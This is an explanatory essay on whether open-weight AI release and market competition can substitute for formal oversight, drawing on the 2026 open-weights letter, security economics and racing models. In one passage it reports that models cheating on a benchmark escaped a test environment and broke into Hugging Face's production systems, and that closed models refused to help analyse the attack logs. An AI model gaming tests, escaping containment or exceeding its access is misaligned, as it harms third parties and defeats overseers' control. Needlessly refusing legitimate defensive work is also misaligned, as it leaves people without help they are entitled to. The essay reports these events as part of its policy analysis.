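# Open-Source AI and Competition as Oversight: The Argument and the Evidence

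## The claim that openness and competition can oversee AI

Most proposals for overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) involve a public body, such as an inspectorate, a licensing office or a court. Many developers, investors and researchers think that much of this oversight happens without one. Outsiders can examine a model once a company publishes it, and competing companies have a reason to point out flaws in each other's products. Critics reply that a company which publishes a powerful model gives up controls it can never recover, and that competition rewards speed more than care. The argument goes back to the open-source software of the 1990s. It became an active issue in American policy in July 2026, after a Chinese company released a downloadable model nearly as capable as the best American ones and officials in Washington began discussing restrictions.

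### Weights, and who holds them

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers. These numbers, called weights, are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run, copy and change the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers of Anthropic's Claude, for example, send text to a server run by Anthropic or a licensed cloud company and receive an answer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but usually not the data or code used to train it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI released under a permissive licence without disclosing the details of its training. A fully open model comes with weights, training data, training code and documentation. The usual example is Olmo, from the American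 research institute Ai2. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, describes Olmo as fully open to date.

Most powerful downloadable models are only open-weight, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although people commonly call all downloadable models "open source". The difference matters for oversight. Anyone with the weights can privately test what a model does thousands of times and study the computation inside it. But an outsider may also need the training data to learn why the model behaves as it does, or whether its developer trained it on the questions in a test it passes.

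Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it can add, change or remove behaviours. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records, and a criminal might fine-tune one until it stops refusing requests. Safeguards are measures against misuse. Developers train some into the model, such as refusing to help with a poison. The service that runs the model applies others by filtering inputs and outputs, and by monitoring and banning accounts. A downloaded copy has only the trained safeguards. Fine-tuning sometimes weakens even these by accident, when the data is ordinary and harmless, according to Tse and colleagues.

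Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall copies that others have already made. A developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this irreversibility among the basic facts about open-weight models, along with their value for research and innovation.

### Five things that oversight has to do

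"Oversight" covers several jobs, and an arrangement can be good at some and useless at others. Suppose a model writes working code for breaking into hospital networks if someone words the request in a certain way.

- Inspection: people outside the company are able to look. They can run the model freely, read its documentation, perhaps study its weights.
- Detection: one of them actually finds the flaw.
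- Correction: a fix reaches the copies in use, which is a stiffer requirement than that a fix exists.
- Sanction: someone answers for the harm, whether to a court, to a regulator or through the loss of customers.
- Prevention: somebody stops a dangerous release before it happens.

A model that anyone may examine and nobody does has inspection without detection. Correction separates open from closed models most sharply. A company that runs a closed model can replace it on its own servers, and every customer then has the fix. A company that has published weights can publish better ones, but Tse and colleagues note that the update works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Closed models, then, tend to be weak on inspection and potentially strong on correction, and open-weight models the other way round. ("Potentially", because the company still has to learn of the flaw and want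 to fix it.)

### The argument in steps

Advocates rarely write the case out as a deduction. Put together from its usual parts, it goes like this:

1. Outsiders can examine open models.
2. Enough competent people do examine them.
3. Somebody fixes what they find.
4. Rival developers expose one another's failings, and customers leave developers whose models are unsafe.
5. So further oversight is unnecessary.

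Step 1 is close to true by definition, apart from the reservation about training data. Steps 2 and 3 are factual claims that could easily hold for a few famous models but fail for thousands of little-known variants. Step 4 does not require open models, since two closed companies can criticise each other, but it does require customers who can tell a safe model from an unsafe one and who care about the difference. In the example above, the victim is a hospital that never bought the model, so it cannot respond by taking its business elsewhere.

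Of the five functions, step 1 supplies inspection, step 2 detection, step 3 correction and step 4 sanction, but no step supplies prevention. The conclusion therefore needs another premise, that the harms worth worrying about will be small enough, or slow enough, for people to repair them afterwards. Some defenders support it by arguing that a release carries little marginal risk, meaning that it makes possible little harm beyond what existing models and other tools already allow, so there is little to prevent. Defenders usually leave the extra premise unstated, though much of the dispute in 2026 is about it.

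Writers often conflate two claims about openness and competition. The weak claim is that they contribute something to oversight. The strong claim is that they are enough, so little or no further oversight is needed. The weak claim has very wide support. Tse and colleagues hold it, listing independent scrutiny and a broader pool of evaluators among the benefits of open release before discussing its risks. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) records a market version of the claim, that open-weight AI acts as a check on large technology firms.

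Many writers also defend the comparative claim that open models are better overseen than closed ones. Manchanda, Boettcher and colleagues (2024), in *The Open-Source Advantage in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, argue that open source is the most robust path to ethical deployment because closed models restrict outside scrutiny and reproduction of results. Even if they are right, the strong claim remains unproved, because the better overseen of two systems can still be badly overseen.

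### From Linux to Llama

The argument's best-known sentence is about software bugs. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) tried to explain why Linux, an operating system that several thousand scattered volunteers were writing in their spare time, worked as well as it did. His short answer was "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." His full claim was that if a project has enough testers and co-developers, someone will quickly identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

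Linus Torvalds, who began Linux, objected to an earlier wording that implied the same person finds and understands a problem. Torvalds said that usually somebody finds the problem and somebody else understands it, and that finding it is harder. So the distinction between detection and correction was there from the start. Raymond describes a process in which users could read the source code, a coordinating developer collected their repairs, and new versions came out so often (in 1991 sometimes more than once a day) that the repairs quickly reached everyone. Raymond's evidence was the success of Linux and of one mail program that Raymond ran in the same style as a test. Researchers have since tested the saying on open-source software more broadly.

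This mechanism works poorly for model weights. A researcher who finds a dangerous behaviour in a model generally can't point to the line responsible, as a programmer can with a bug in Linux. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, made this objection in an interview cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, saying that open source works well for operating systems but that nobody can scrutinize AI models in the same way.

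The saying's general idea nonetheless passed into AI policy. Mozilla's 2023 *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* called openness "an antidote, not a poison". Its 1,821 signers included the security expert Bruce Schneier, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Deborah Raji, and two government ministers. They acknowledged that people can abuse open models but said the same of proprietary ones. Theirs is clearly the weak claim, because they wanted openness partly to help regulators monitor large AI systems. They feared that "the wrong kind of regulation" would concentrate power.

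Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, came much closer to the strong claim in the same year. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he urged governments to let large companies and startups build AI as fast as they could, and to put no regulatory barriers in the way of open-source AI. He relied on existing criminal law and the defensive use of AI to deal with misuse. Even his position therefore depends partly on courts, and not only on openness and competition.

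Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 essay for Meta, which had just released its largest open-weight Llama model, combined the transparency argument with the argument that wide deployment means "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". The larger actors are supposed to win because they have more computing power, so this kind of check requires no inspection. But a year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must be careful about what it chose to open-source because of the risks of superintelligence, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*.

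### The letter of July 24, 2026

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) ranked it among the most capable models anywhere. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions.

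Eight days after the release, 25 companies and groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reported 235 signers on August 2, and a later copy of the letter lists about 270 names.

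Most of the text is about economics: cheaper access, competition at every level from chips to applications, and customers who do not depend on a single supplier. Safety takes up two paragraphs. The signers concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that closed models can be breached, misused, or "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open weights, they argue, a broad community can examine the models, find vulnerabilities and build safeguards, as happened with open-source software.

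The criticism of closed models is fair, but it covers only inspection and detection. Outsiders can question a closed model through its service, but some research on what happens inside a model requires the weights. The signers address correction by saying that many teams will find and repair vulnerabilities, but they do not explain how a repair would reach a copy whose owner does not want it repaired.

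The letter's wording about safety is cautious (openness "may be one of the most important paths"), so it makes the weak claim. Its policy requests go further. The signers ask for public investment in computing power and shared tools, no "premature restrictions", and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". They do not ask for any test before release. A government that followed the letter would wait for harm before responding, which makes sense only if the unstated premise about repair is true.

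Both sides can cite an incident from the same month. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* treats this as a real-world test of the argument that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, since nobody could revoke such a model after publishing it. But the models that broke in belonged to a closed-model company. And when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so its staff used open models that they could run themselves.

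### The case against

The fullest version of the opposing argument came three years before the letter. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) accept that open source has done more good than harm for most software and for most AI up to that time, but they deny that the benefit carries over to the most capable models. Publishing the code of ordinary software helps defenders more than attackers, and they expect the reverse for these models. They argue that attackers can switch off safeguards, fine-tune new dangerous abilities into a model, and learn more about possible exploits than they could from outside. They also argue that research into a model's weaknesses is slow and expensive, that fixes are often complicated and hard to apply, and that fixes fail to spread, partly because malicious users have every incentive to refuse them.

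They propose ways to get some of the same scrutiny at less risk, such as staged release and special access for researchers and auditors, rather than keeping such models secret. They also want governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough. In 2023 they wrote that models of the time had arguably not yet reached the threshold for the most extreme risks, so their concern about those risks was a forecast.

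Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied directly to the 2026 letter in a statement that the company published on July 27. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His first concern was that authoritarian governments could have more powerful models than America, a risk that hardly depends on whether anyone publishes the weights. His second was that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models' own aims could go wrong. He thought open-weight models were potentially riskier in this respect, because guardrails and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

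Amodei instead wanted to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to act against distillation on a large scale. He also wanted mandatory safety tests for any model above a certain level of capability, whether or not its developer publishes the weights.

Amodei largely agreed with the signers on competition and customer control, but disputed their assertions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought the opposite at least as likely, and gave the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly while a defence would take years even in the best case. If that is right, repairing the damage afterwards is not a solution, and step 5 fails even if steps 1 to 4 all hold. Amodei wanted tests to settle such questions case by case. Testing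 would have to be global to be effective, and so would need China's agreement, a difficulty acknowledged in the statement.

In August, OpenAI president Greg Brockman gave a warning about timing in *The Defender's Window*. He wrote that OpenAI had been releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them a head start, but that other companies had since published open-weight models "only a few months behind the frontier". The UK government's AI Security Institute similarly found, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. This delay, called the capability lag, limits what any closed developer's caution can achieve. Brockman advised using the months well and did not ask for restrictions on open weights.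 OpenAI had signed the letter only weeks earlier.

Some people at the competing companies also criticised competition. On July 28, according to Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. Willison summarises their worry as intense competitive pressure, combined with AI speeding up AI research. Their request is testimony and doesn't measure the effects of competition, but it comes from people at the companies whose competition is supposed to provide oversight.

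One advocate of open models has since stated the premise about repair openly. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits an earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model known for its hacking ability, had been released with open weights in April. By October 30, after a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the claim but was "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert still believed that people are good at muddling through and patching what is urgent.

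### Who stands to gain

Axios observed that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells chips, which every additional model needs. Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face make or host open models, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that can build on them. On the other side, Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei conceded that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but denied that this had ever been the goal. Anthropic does have a stake in the distillation measure because, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*,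 Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model. Brockman recommends OpenAI's security products in his post and adds that competitors sell them too. Seger and colleagues worked mostly at universities and research institutes and had no model to sell.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight, although having an interest does not make an argument wrong. The signatures of Google and OpenAI seem to be weak examples, because both companies also publish some open-weight models and signed only after the letter was already a success. A better example is the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Brockman's warning had referred to a forthcoming open-weight model, which The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identified as Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In November, Z.ai staff wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues with the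 safety organisation Concordia AI. In it, Z.ai, whose standing rests on open weights, accepts that outsiders can remove the safeguards from such models and that it cannot see what happens to the models after release. It therefore accepts that evaluations before release should trigger precautions at a lower level of capability than they would for a closed model.

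## What theory predicts about open scrutiny and rivalry

Economists and security researchers were modelling the effects of open scrutiny and competition well before anyone could download a language model. Their models show what would have to be true for scrutiny or competition to work as oversight, and some of those conditions are easy to miss when people argue in words alone. The models don't measure how much checking open AI models receive or how AI companies behave.

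### A case where openness makes no difference

Raymond's point that many eyeballs make bugs easier to find applies to attackers as well as defenders. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson examined which side gains more from openness, by which he meant only that flaws are easier to find. He concluded that in an ideal world neither side gains more.

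The argument starts from a rule, known for years to engineers of safety-critical software, that a large system won't run for 100,000 hours between failures unless someone has tested it for at least that long. Testing tends to find the flaws that cause frequent failures first. A flaw that causes a failure every ten minutes or so will probably turn up within the first half hour, while one that causes a failure every ten years will probably survive. After t hours of testing, most of the remaining flaws take longer than t hours to cause a failure. Each rarely does, but there are many of them, and together they cause about K/t failures per hour, where K depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the testing time only halves the failure rate, so reliability improves slowly.

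If programmers remove each flaw as soon as it causes a failure, the failure rate can only fall. So if the rate at hour t is E, at least E × t flaws must have come to light by then. That number can't exceed K, the number of flaws the program had at the start, so E can't exceed K/t. The rate stays close to that ceiling if flaws vary widely in how often they cause failures, with about as many appearing every 10 to 100 hours as every 100 to 1,000. Anderson derives this pattern for large programs after long testing.

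Now suppose that secrecy makes every flaw λ times harder to find, and take K = 1, t = 1,000 hours and λ = 10. In an open system, 1,000 hours of testing bring the failure rate down to one per 1,000 hours, so an attacker should expect to spend about 1,000 hours finding a flaw. In a closed system, the testers work without the source code, so their 1,000 hours are only as effective as 100 hours of open testing. This leaves a failure rate of one per 100 hours for anyone who can read the code. An attacker who can't read it takes ten times as long, so the rate is again one per 1,000 hours, and the effects of secrecy on testing and attack cancel out.

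The cancellation depends on testers and attackers having the same access. If the testers have the code and the attackers don't, the rate falls to 1 in 10,000. A company with a closed AI model is roughly in this position, because its staff can study weights that attackers can't see. On these numbers, the company keeps its advantage only if opening the system would attract less than ten times the testing its own staff do. For commercial software, Anderson expected outside effort to dominate quickly, because a few dozen paid testers are followed by perhaps tens of thousands of people trying an early version. The factor of ten may also overstate the advantage of secrecy. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of Anderson's argument, cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for mature software.

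Some readers took the result to mean that openness never matters. Anderson replied by comparing it to auction theory. In theory, a seller earns the same on average from any auction that meets certain conditions, yet when European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, very small differences in the rules led to huge differences in revenue. Such a theorem is useful because it directs attention to the conditions that fail in practice.

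### Where the symmetry breaks

Anderson's conditions are that a system has many independent flaws, that people discover them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found.

The condition about fixes matters most for AI. It often fails even for ordinary software, where vendors delay repairs and customers put off installing them for fear of breaking something. In the formula, t stops growing for a copy that its owner no longer updates. If updates stop after 100 hours of testing, that copy's failure rate stays at 1 in 100, however many hours other people spend testing afterwards. The owner may be even worse off, because attackers can use each published repair to find the flaw in copies that lack it. Anderson reports an argument by the researcher Eric Rescorla that if flaws are plentiful and independent, finding and publishing them might do net harm, because patched software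 becomes only slightly harder to attack while unpatched software becomes trivially easy to attack.

Updates to open weights are just as optional. In Anderson's analysis, the attacker breaks into a system whose owner wants it repaired. The symmetry result doesn't cover misuse of a downloaded model, because the person misusing it is both the attacker and the owner.

Discovery isn't random either. Anderson compares attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who can concentrate on one bank while the sheriff's men have to defend them all. If a system has a million flaws, each of which appears once in a billion hours, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the attacker's is among them. Something similar might hold for language models, since people can word a harmful request in an enormous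 number of ways, but this is an analogy and the figures don't carry over.

Flaws are not always independent, which can help either defenders or attackers. When many flaws share a cause, defenders can sometimes remove them all at once. But after the security processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs had gone almost unexamined for some 20 years, researchers published the first attacks, and many more followed quickly, leaving the technology largely ineffective. Variants fine-tuned from one open-weight model probably share many weaknesses too, so an attack on one may work on the others.

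Several departures from the ideal favour openness. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K. Testers differ in skills and habits, so a second tester often quickly finds new flaws in software that the first had tested until it seemed reliable. Hostile testers also tend to be better than those the vendor employs. Vendors, meanwhile, have reasons to keep quiet about flaws. Anderson's team had seen companies ship a repair only after television publicity, and once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publication, which the vendor spent arguing over which department was to blame. Outside scrutiny can therefore put pressure on developers as well as inform them, though the pressure works on a developer who still controls the product.

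### Why more checkers can mean less checking

The t in Anderson's formula is the testing that people actually do. Openness increases the number of people who could test, but this may not lead to more testing. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) describes a simple social science model of why. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does a job that takes effort, and everyone loses if nobody does it, but each member would rather leave it to somebody else.

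Suppose N people each decide whether to check a newly released model for a serious flaw, without knowing what the others will do. Checking takes effort worth c, and each person gains b if at least one person checks, with b larger than c. A person should therefore check only if nobody else will. If everyone behaves alike, the only stable outcome is that each person checks with some probability, set so that checking and staying out are equally attractive. Checking yields b − c, while staying out yields b if anyone else checks and nothing otherwise. The two are equal when the chance that all N − 1 others stay out is c/b. Each person therefore stays out with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that nobody checks is (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

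If checking costs a fifth of what it is worth to each person, so that c/b = 0.2, the formula gives these results:

| People who could check | Chance that a given person checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

As the group grows from two people, the average number who check hardly changes (it stays between 1.6 and 1.7), but whether anyone checks depends more and more on luck. The chance that nobody checks never rises above c/b, so easy checks, such as typing a few hostile questions into a model, are fairly likely to get done even in a large group. The dilemma is more serious for checks that take a great deal of effort, such as finding out whether the model would really help someone make a pathogen.

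Applying the dilemma to AI models is an illustration, not a finding. The values of c and b are invented, and real checkers can see what others have published, divide up the work, or check models for pleasure or reputation. A second check may also catch something the first missed, whereas in the game extra checks add nothing. Anderson mentions the legal scholar Yochai Benkler's argument that a large community can include people willing to do almost any task for next to nothing. Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke cite theoretical and empirical studies in which larger groups do better. *Let George Do It*, another paper on the volunteer's dilemma, sets out the prediction that larger groups more often end up with no volunteer, but adds that examples of large groups overcoming such problems aren't hard to find.

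Besides the outcome in which everyone takes a chance, the game has stable outcomes in which one particular person always checks and the rest rely on it. A group that can appoint or pay someone to check therefore has no dilemma. Adding people to a rota may not be enough, because the free riding can return. Cheng (2005) showed in *Redundancy and Reliability* that a system with more redundant staff on a task can be less reliable than one with fewer. A particular person needs to be responsible for checking, and access to the weights doesn't give anyone that responsibility.

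In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian treats effort as a matter of degree and asks how different people's efforts combine, using a city wall as an example. In a total-effort system, the wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work. In a weakest-link system, an enemy will cross at the lowest point, so the least effort decides the outcome. In a best-shot system, there are several walls and only the highest counts.

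When reliability depends on total effort, the person with the most to gain relative to cost does all the work, and everyone else free rides. If people are identical, total effort stays the same however many there are, although the amount worth doing grows. Suppose the chance of failure shrinks exponentially with total effort, and each person has ten times as much at stake as a unit of effort costs. If people consider only their own losses, they will stop when the chance of failure is 10%, whether there are ten of them or a thousand. If they also considered one another's losses, ten people would continue until it was 1%, and a thousand until it was 0.01%.

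When some people can do the work more easily than others, a larger group helps because it is more likely to include someone who can do it with little effort. Under weakest-link conditions, where the outcome depends on the least careful member, the same variety does harm because a larger group is also more likely to include someone who finds care difficult. For open models, this suggests that more people improve detection but make correction harder. One talented outsider can find a flaw on behalf of everyone. But if an attacker needs only one unrepaired copy, a repair has to reach every copy, and each additional operator is another chance of failure.

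Varian also considered the case where one party acts first. The first mover can sometimes do nothing and leave all the work to the other party, even one that cares less about reliability but can no longer count on anyone else. In the total-effort case, reliability is then the same as or lower than when everyone acts at once. A developer who publishes a lightly tested model and waits for the community to examine it has much the same opportunity to leave the work to others.

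Varian proposes legal remedies. In the total-effort case, a court or regulator should charge the cost of a failure to whoever could have prevented the failure most cheaply. In the weakest-link case, that kind of strict liability isn't enough in general, so the court needs to set a standard of due care and charge anyone who falls below it. For an AI model, the developer could often prevent failures most cheaply, at least before release. Such rules are easy to reconcile with the weak claim but awkward for the strong one, because they rely on penalties that come from neither openness nor competition.

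### Whether publication helps attack or defence

Anderson asked who finds the flaws in an open system. But when the published work is itself a tool, attackers and defenders can both use it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines whether publishing research gives more help to people who would misuse it or to people who would guard against misuse. They wrote after OpenAI withheld the full weights of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Critics of that decision had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers normally warn the vendor about a flaw and then publish it.

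How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they can use the knowledge and whether they would have got it anyway. Those who gain most are competent enough to apply the work but not to produce it themselves, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". A new scientific idea helps groups that are already strong, working code helps weaker ones, and trained weights are especially useful to people who can't afford to train a model.

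Defenders gain under the same two conditions, but their gain also depends on how many people the publication prompts to work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how easily it can be spread. For software flaws, all three factors favour defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many machines install it automatically.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with the locks in apartment buildings and hotels, where one master key opens every door. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a method for working out the master key from an ordinary one. Publishing was normal in that field, but locksmiths called the decision irresponsible. No simple repair would fully solve the problem, and owners all over the world would have had to replace their locks by hand. The imbalance is greater with nuclear weapons, because the design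 of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

They expected AI to resemble software less than AI researchers assumed, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Programs that detect artificial speech or text might help, but an attacker can train against a detector, and running one on every telephone call would be costly and intrusive. The team behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that if they filtered out the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect until they retrained the detector.

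Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common form of the argument from marginal risk. A researcher may say that publishing changes little because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, they all publish, each with a good excuse. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right for a rule that governments or companies could adopt together. It is less persuasive as advice to one company whose rivals have already decided to publish, because the company gives something up by holding back and may protect nobody.

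They tentatively judge that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They support this with examples and reasoning, not a count of cases, and they leave out the benefits of openness to science and the economy. Under their criteria, whether the open models of 2026 help defenders probably depends on the threat. Software flaws are the easiest to repair, which gives some support to Lambert's hope that people will patch what is urgent when models find such flaws. Conditions are much less favourable to defenders against voice fraud and biological weapons.

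### Racing

A well-known argument holds that rivalry makes companies less safe, contrary to the idea that rivals will keep one another safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

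A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a working AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose that all n teams have the same safety level, s, and one considers lowering its own slightly. Each small unit of safety it gives up raises its chance of winning by 1/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds a unit of risk to the 1/n of races it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. More rivals therefore lead to less safety, because when there are many teams, each expects to lose most of the time and so bears little of the risk created by its own corner-cutting.

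When all teams know each other's ability, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level s can rise to its lead divided by e, up to full safety, before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to take greater risks and overtake it. A leader with a rival close behind therefore takes hardly any precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues give a formula for the chance of disaster in each case. With µ = 2, so that the range of ability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution, the formulas give:

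| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge generally increase the danger here. But if teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking (high µ), extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. When enmity and µ are both low, full public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though having no knowledge is safer than either.

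These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with a finish line, a winner who takes nearly everything, and no customers, courts or regulators. It also assumes that safety always slows development. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out that being first is often worth less than people think, since a later company can learn from the leader's spending and mistakes. They also point out that AI development may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. A smaller advantage from being first gives companies less reason to cut corners, but a perpetual contest can still reward haste, especially when the gaps between companies are small.

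Open release narrows the gaps between AI developers. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that if every developer has the same algorithms and code, only computing power and data still separate them, and more developers will be close to the front. Suppose a leading developer needs six more months to make a finished system controllable. It can take that time if it has a two-year lead, but if its rivals are a month behind, it will lose its lead to any rival that doesn't also stop. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one won't. The same applies to any precaution that makes a system slower or less capable. Competition can therefore prevent a developer from being careful even if everyone who works there wants to be.

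Bostrom judged openness about safety methods to be plainly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. Safety work may gain more than other work from outside scrutiny. Capability is constantly tested, so people can more easily deceive themselves about whether their AI is safe than about whether it is capable. Outsiders may also care more about safety as a public good. Bostrom also welcomed openness about a developer's goals and governance. Openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it lets society prepare but may also intensify the race. Bostrom worried most about the release of science and source code close to the arrival of very advanced AI, and expected such releases to bring mostly benefits for earlier systems.

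In *Racing to the Precipice*, the dangerous knowledge is about rivals' ability. Verifying one another's precautions would be different, because developers could then agree to maintain them. Published weights reveal a good deal about what a rival can do, but much less about the precautions in its next project.

Some people hope for another kind of rivalry, in which many AI systems of similar strength hold one another in check. Bostrom found this "quite problematic" as an argument for openness. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may have the same defect and fail together. Even if the systems do restrain one another, they may not do so for the benefit of humans.

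### What customers would have to see

The racing model leaves out the fear of losing customers, the force that defenders of competition rely on most. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, gave the classic account of how that fear can keep a company honest. They assumed that there were no courts or regulators to rely on and that managers cared only about money. In their model, buyers can't judge quality before they buy, but they find out afterwards and tell one another at no cost. A company that sells a poor product at the price of a good one makes a quick profit and then loses every customer who wanted the good one.

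Even then the threat may not be enough. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the company earns nothing extra from staying honest, so it loses nothing by cheating. Quality survives only if honest sellers earn a continuing premium that is worth more over time than the one-time gain from cheating. At an interest rate of 5%, a company will stay honest as long as a period of cheating would bring in less than 21 times what it earns in a period of honest trade.

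The model therefore supports competition that gives customers somewhere else to go, but price competition that removes all profit also removes the incentive to protect a reputation. This is a problem for open weights, because a developer who gives an AI model away earns no premium on it, and the companies that host it compete to run an identical file. Reputation can still matter if the developer sells something else, such as a hosted version or other products under the same name. An anonymous person who uploads a modified model has much less to lose. Klein and Leffler also assume that buyers know who made the product and that a disgraced company can't start again under a new name. Where buyers can't tell producers apart, one producer's bad work damages the reputation of all of them, so each has less reason to be careful.

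Anderson and Moore wrote in *Information Security Economics* that most users can't tell good security from bad, so developers get no reward for strengthening their code. Certificates help buyers only if somebody has an incentive to make them accurate. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), which reproduces the passage about users, also includes the observation that some official evaluation schemes were so badly run that approved products were less secure than random ones.

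Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this reasoning to AI. They accepted that markets reward safety when companies and customers both know how safe products are, and when customers prefer safer products enough to pay for them or refuse the alternatives. But they expected AI customers to lack that information. Passengers can't inspect the software that flies an aircraft, and customers are no better able to judge a complex model whose own developer has trouble explaining its decisions. Customers could wait to see which models cause harm, but somebody has to suffer the harm first, which makes this a poor way to learn about irreversible failures.

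For reputation to work as a check, buyers must be able to tell whose model they are using and whether anyone has altered it. They must also be able to recognise unsafe behaviour, trace it to the model, and hear what happened to other customers, all early enough to change supplier before the damage is done. Openness could help with some of this, because outsiders can test an open-weight model and publish comparisons that no ordinary customer could make. On this view, independent testing and competition complement each other, and without testing, competition rewards whatever customers can see, such as speed and price.

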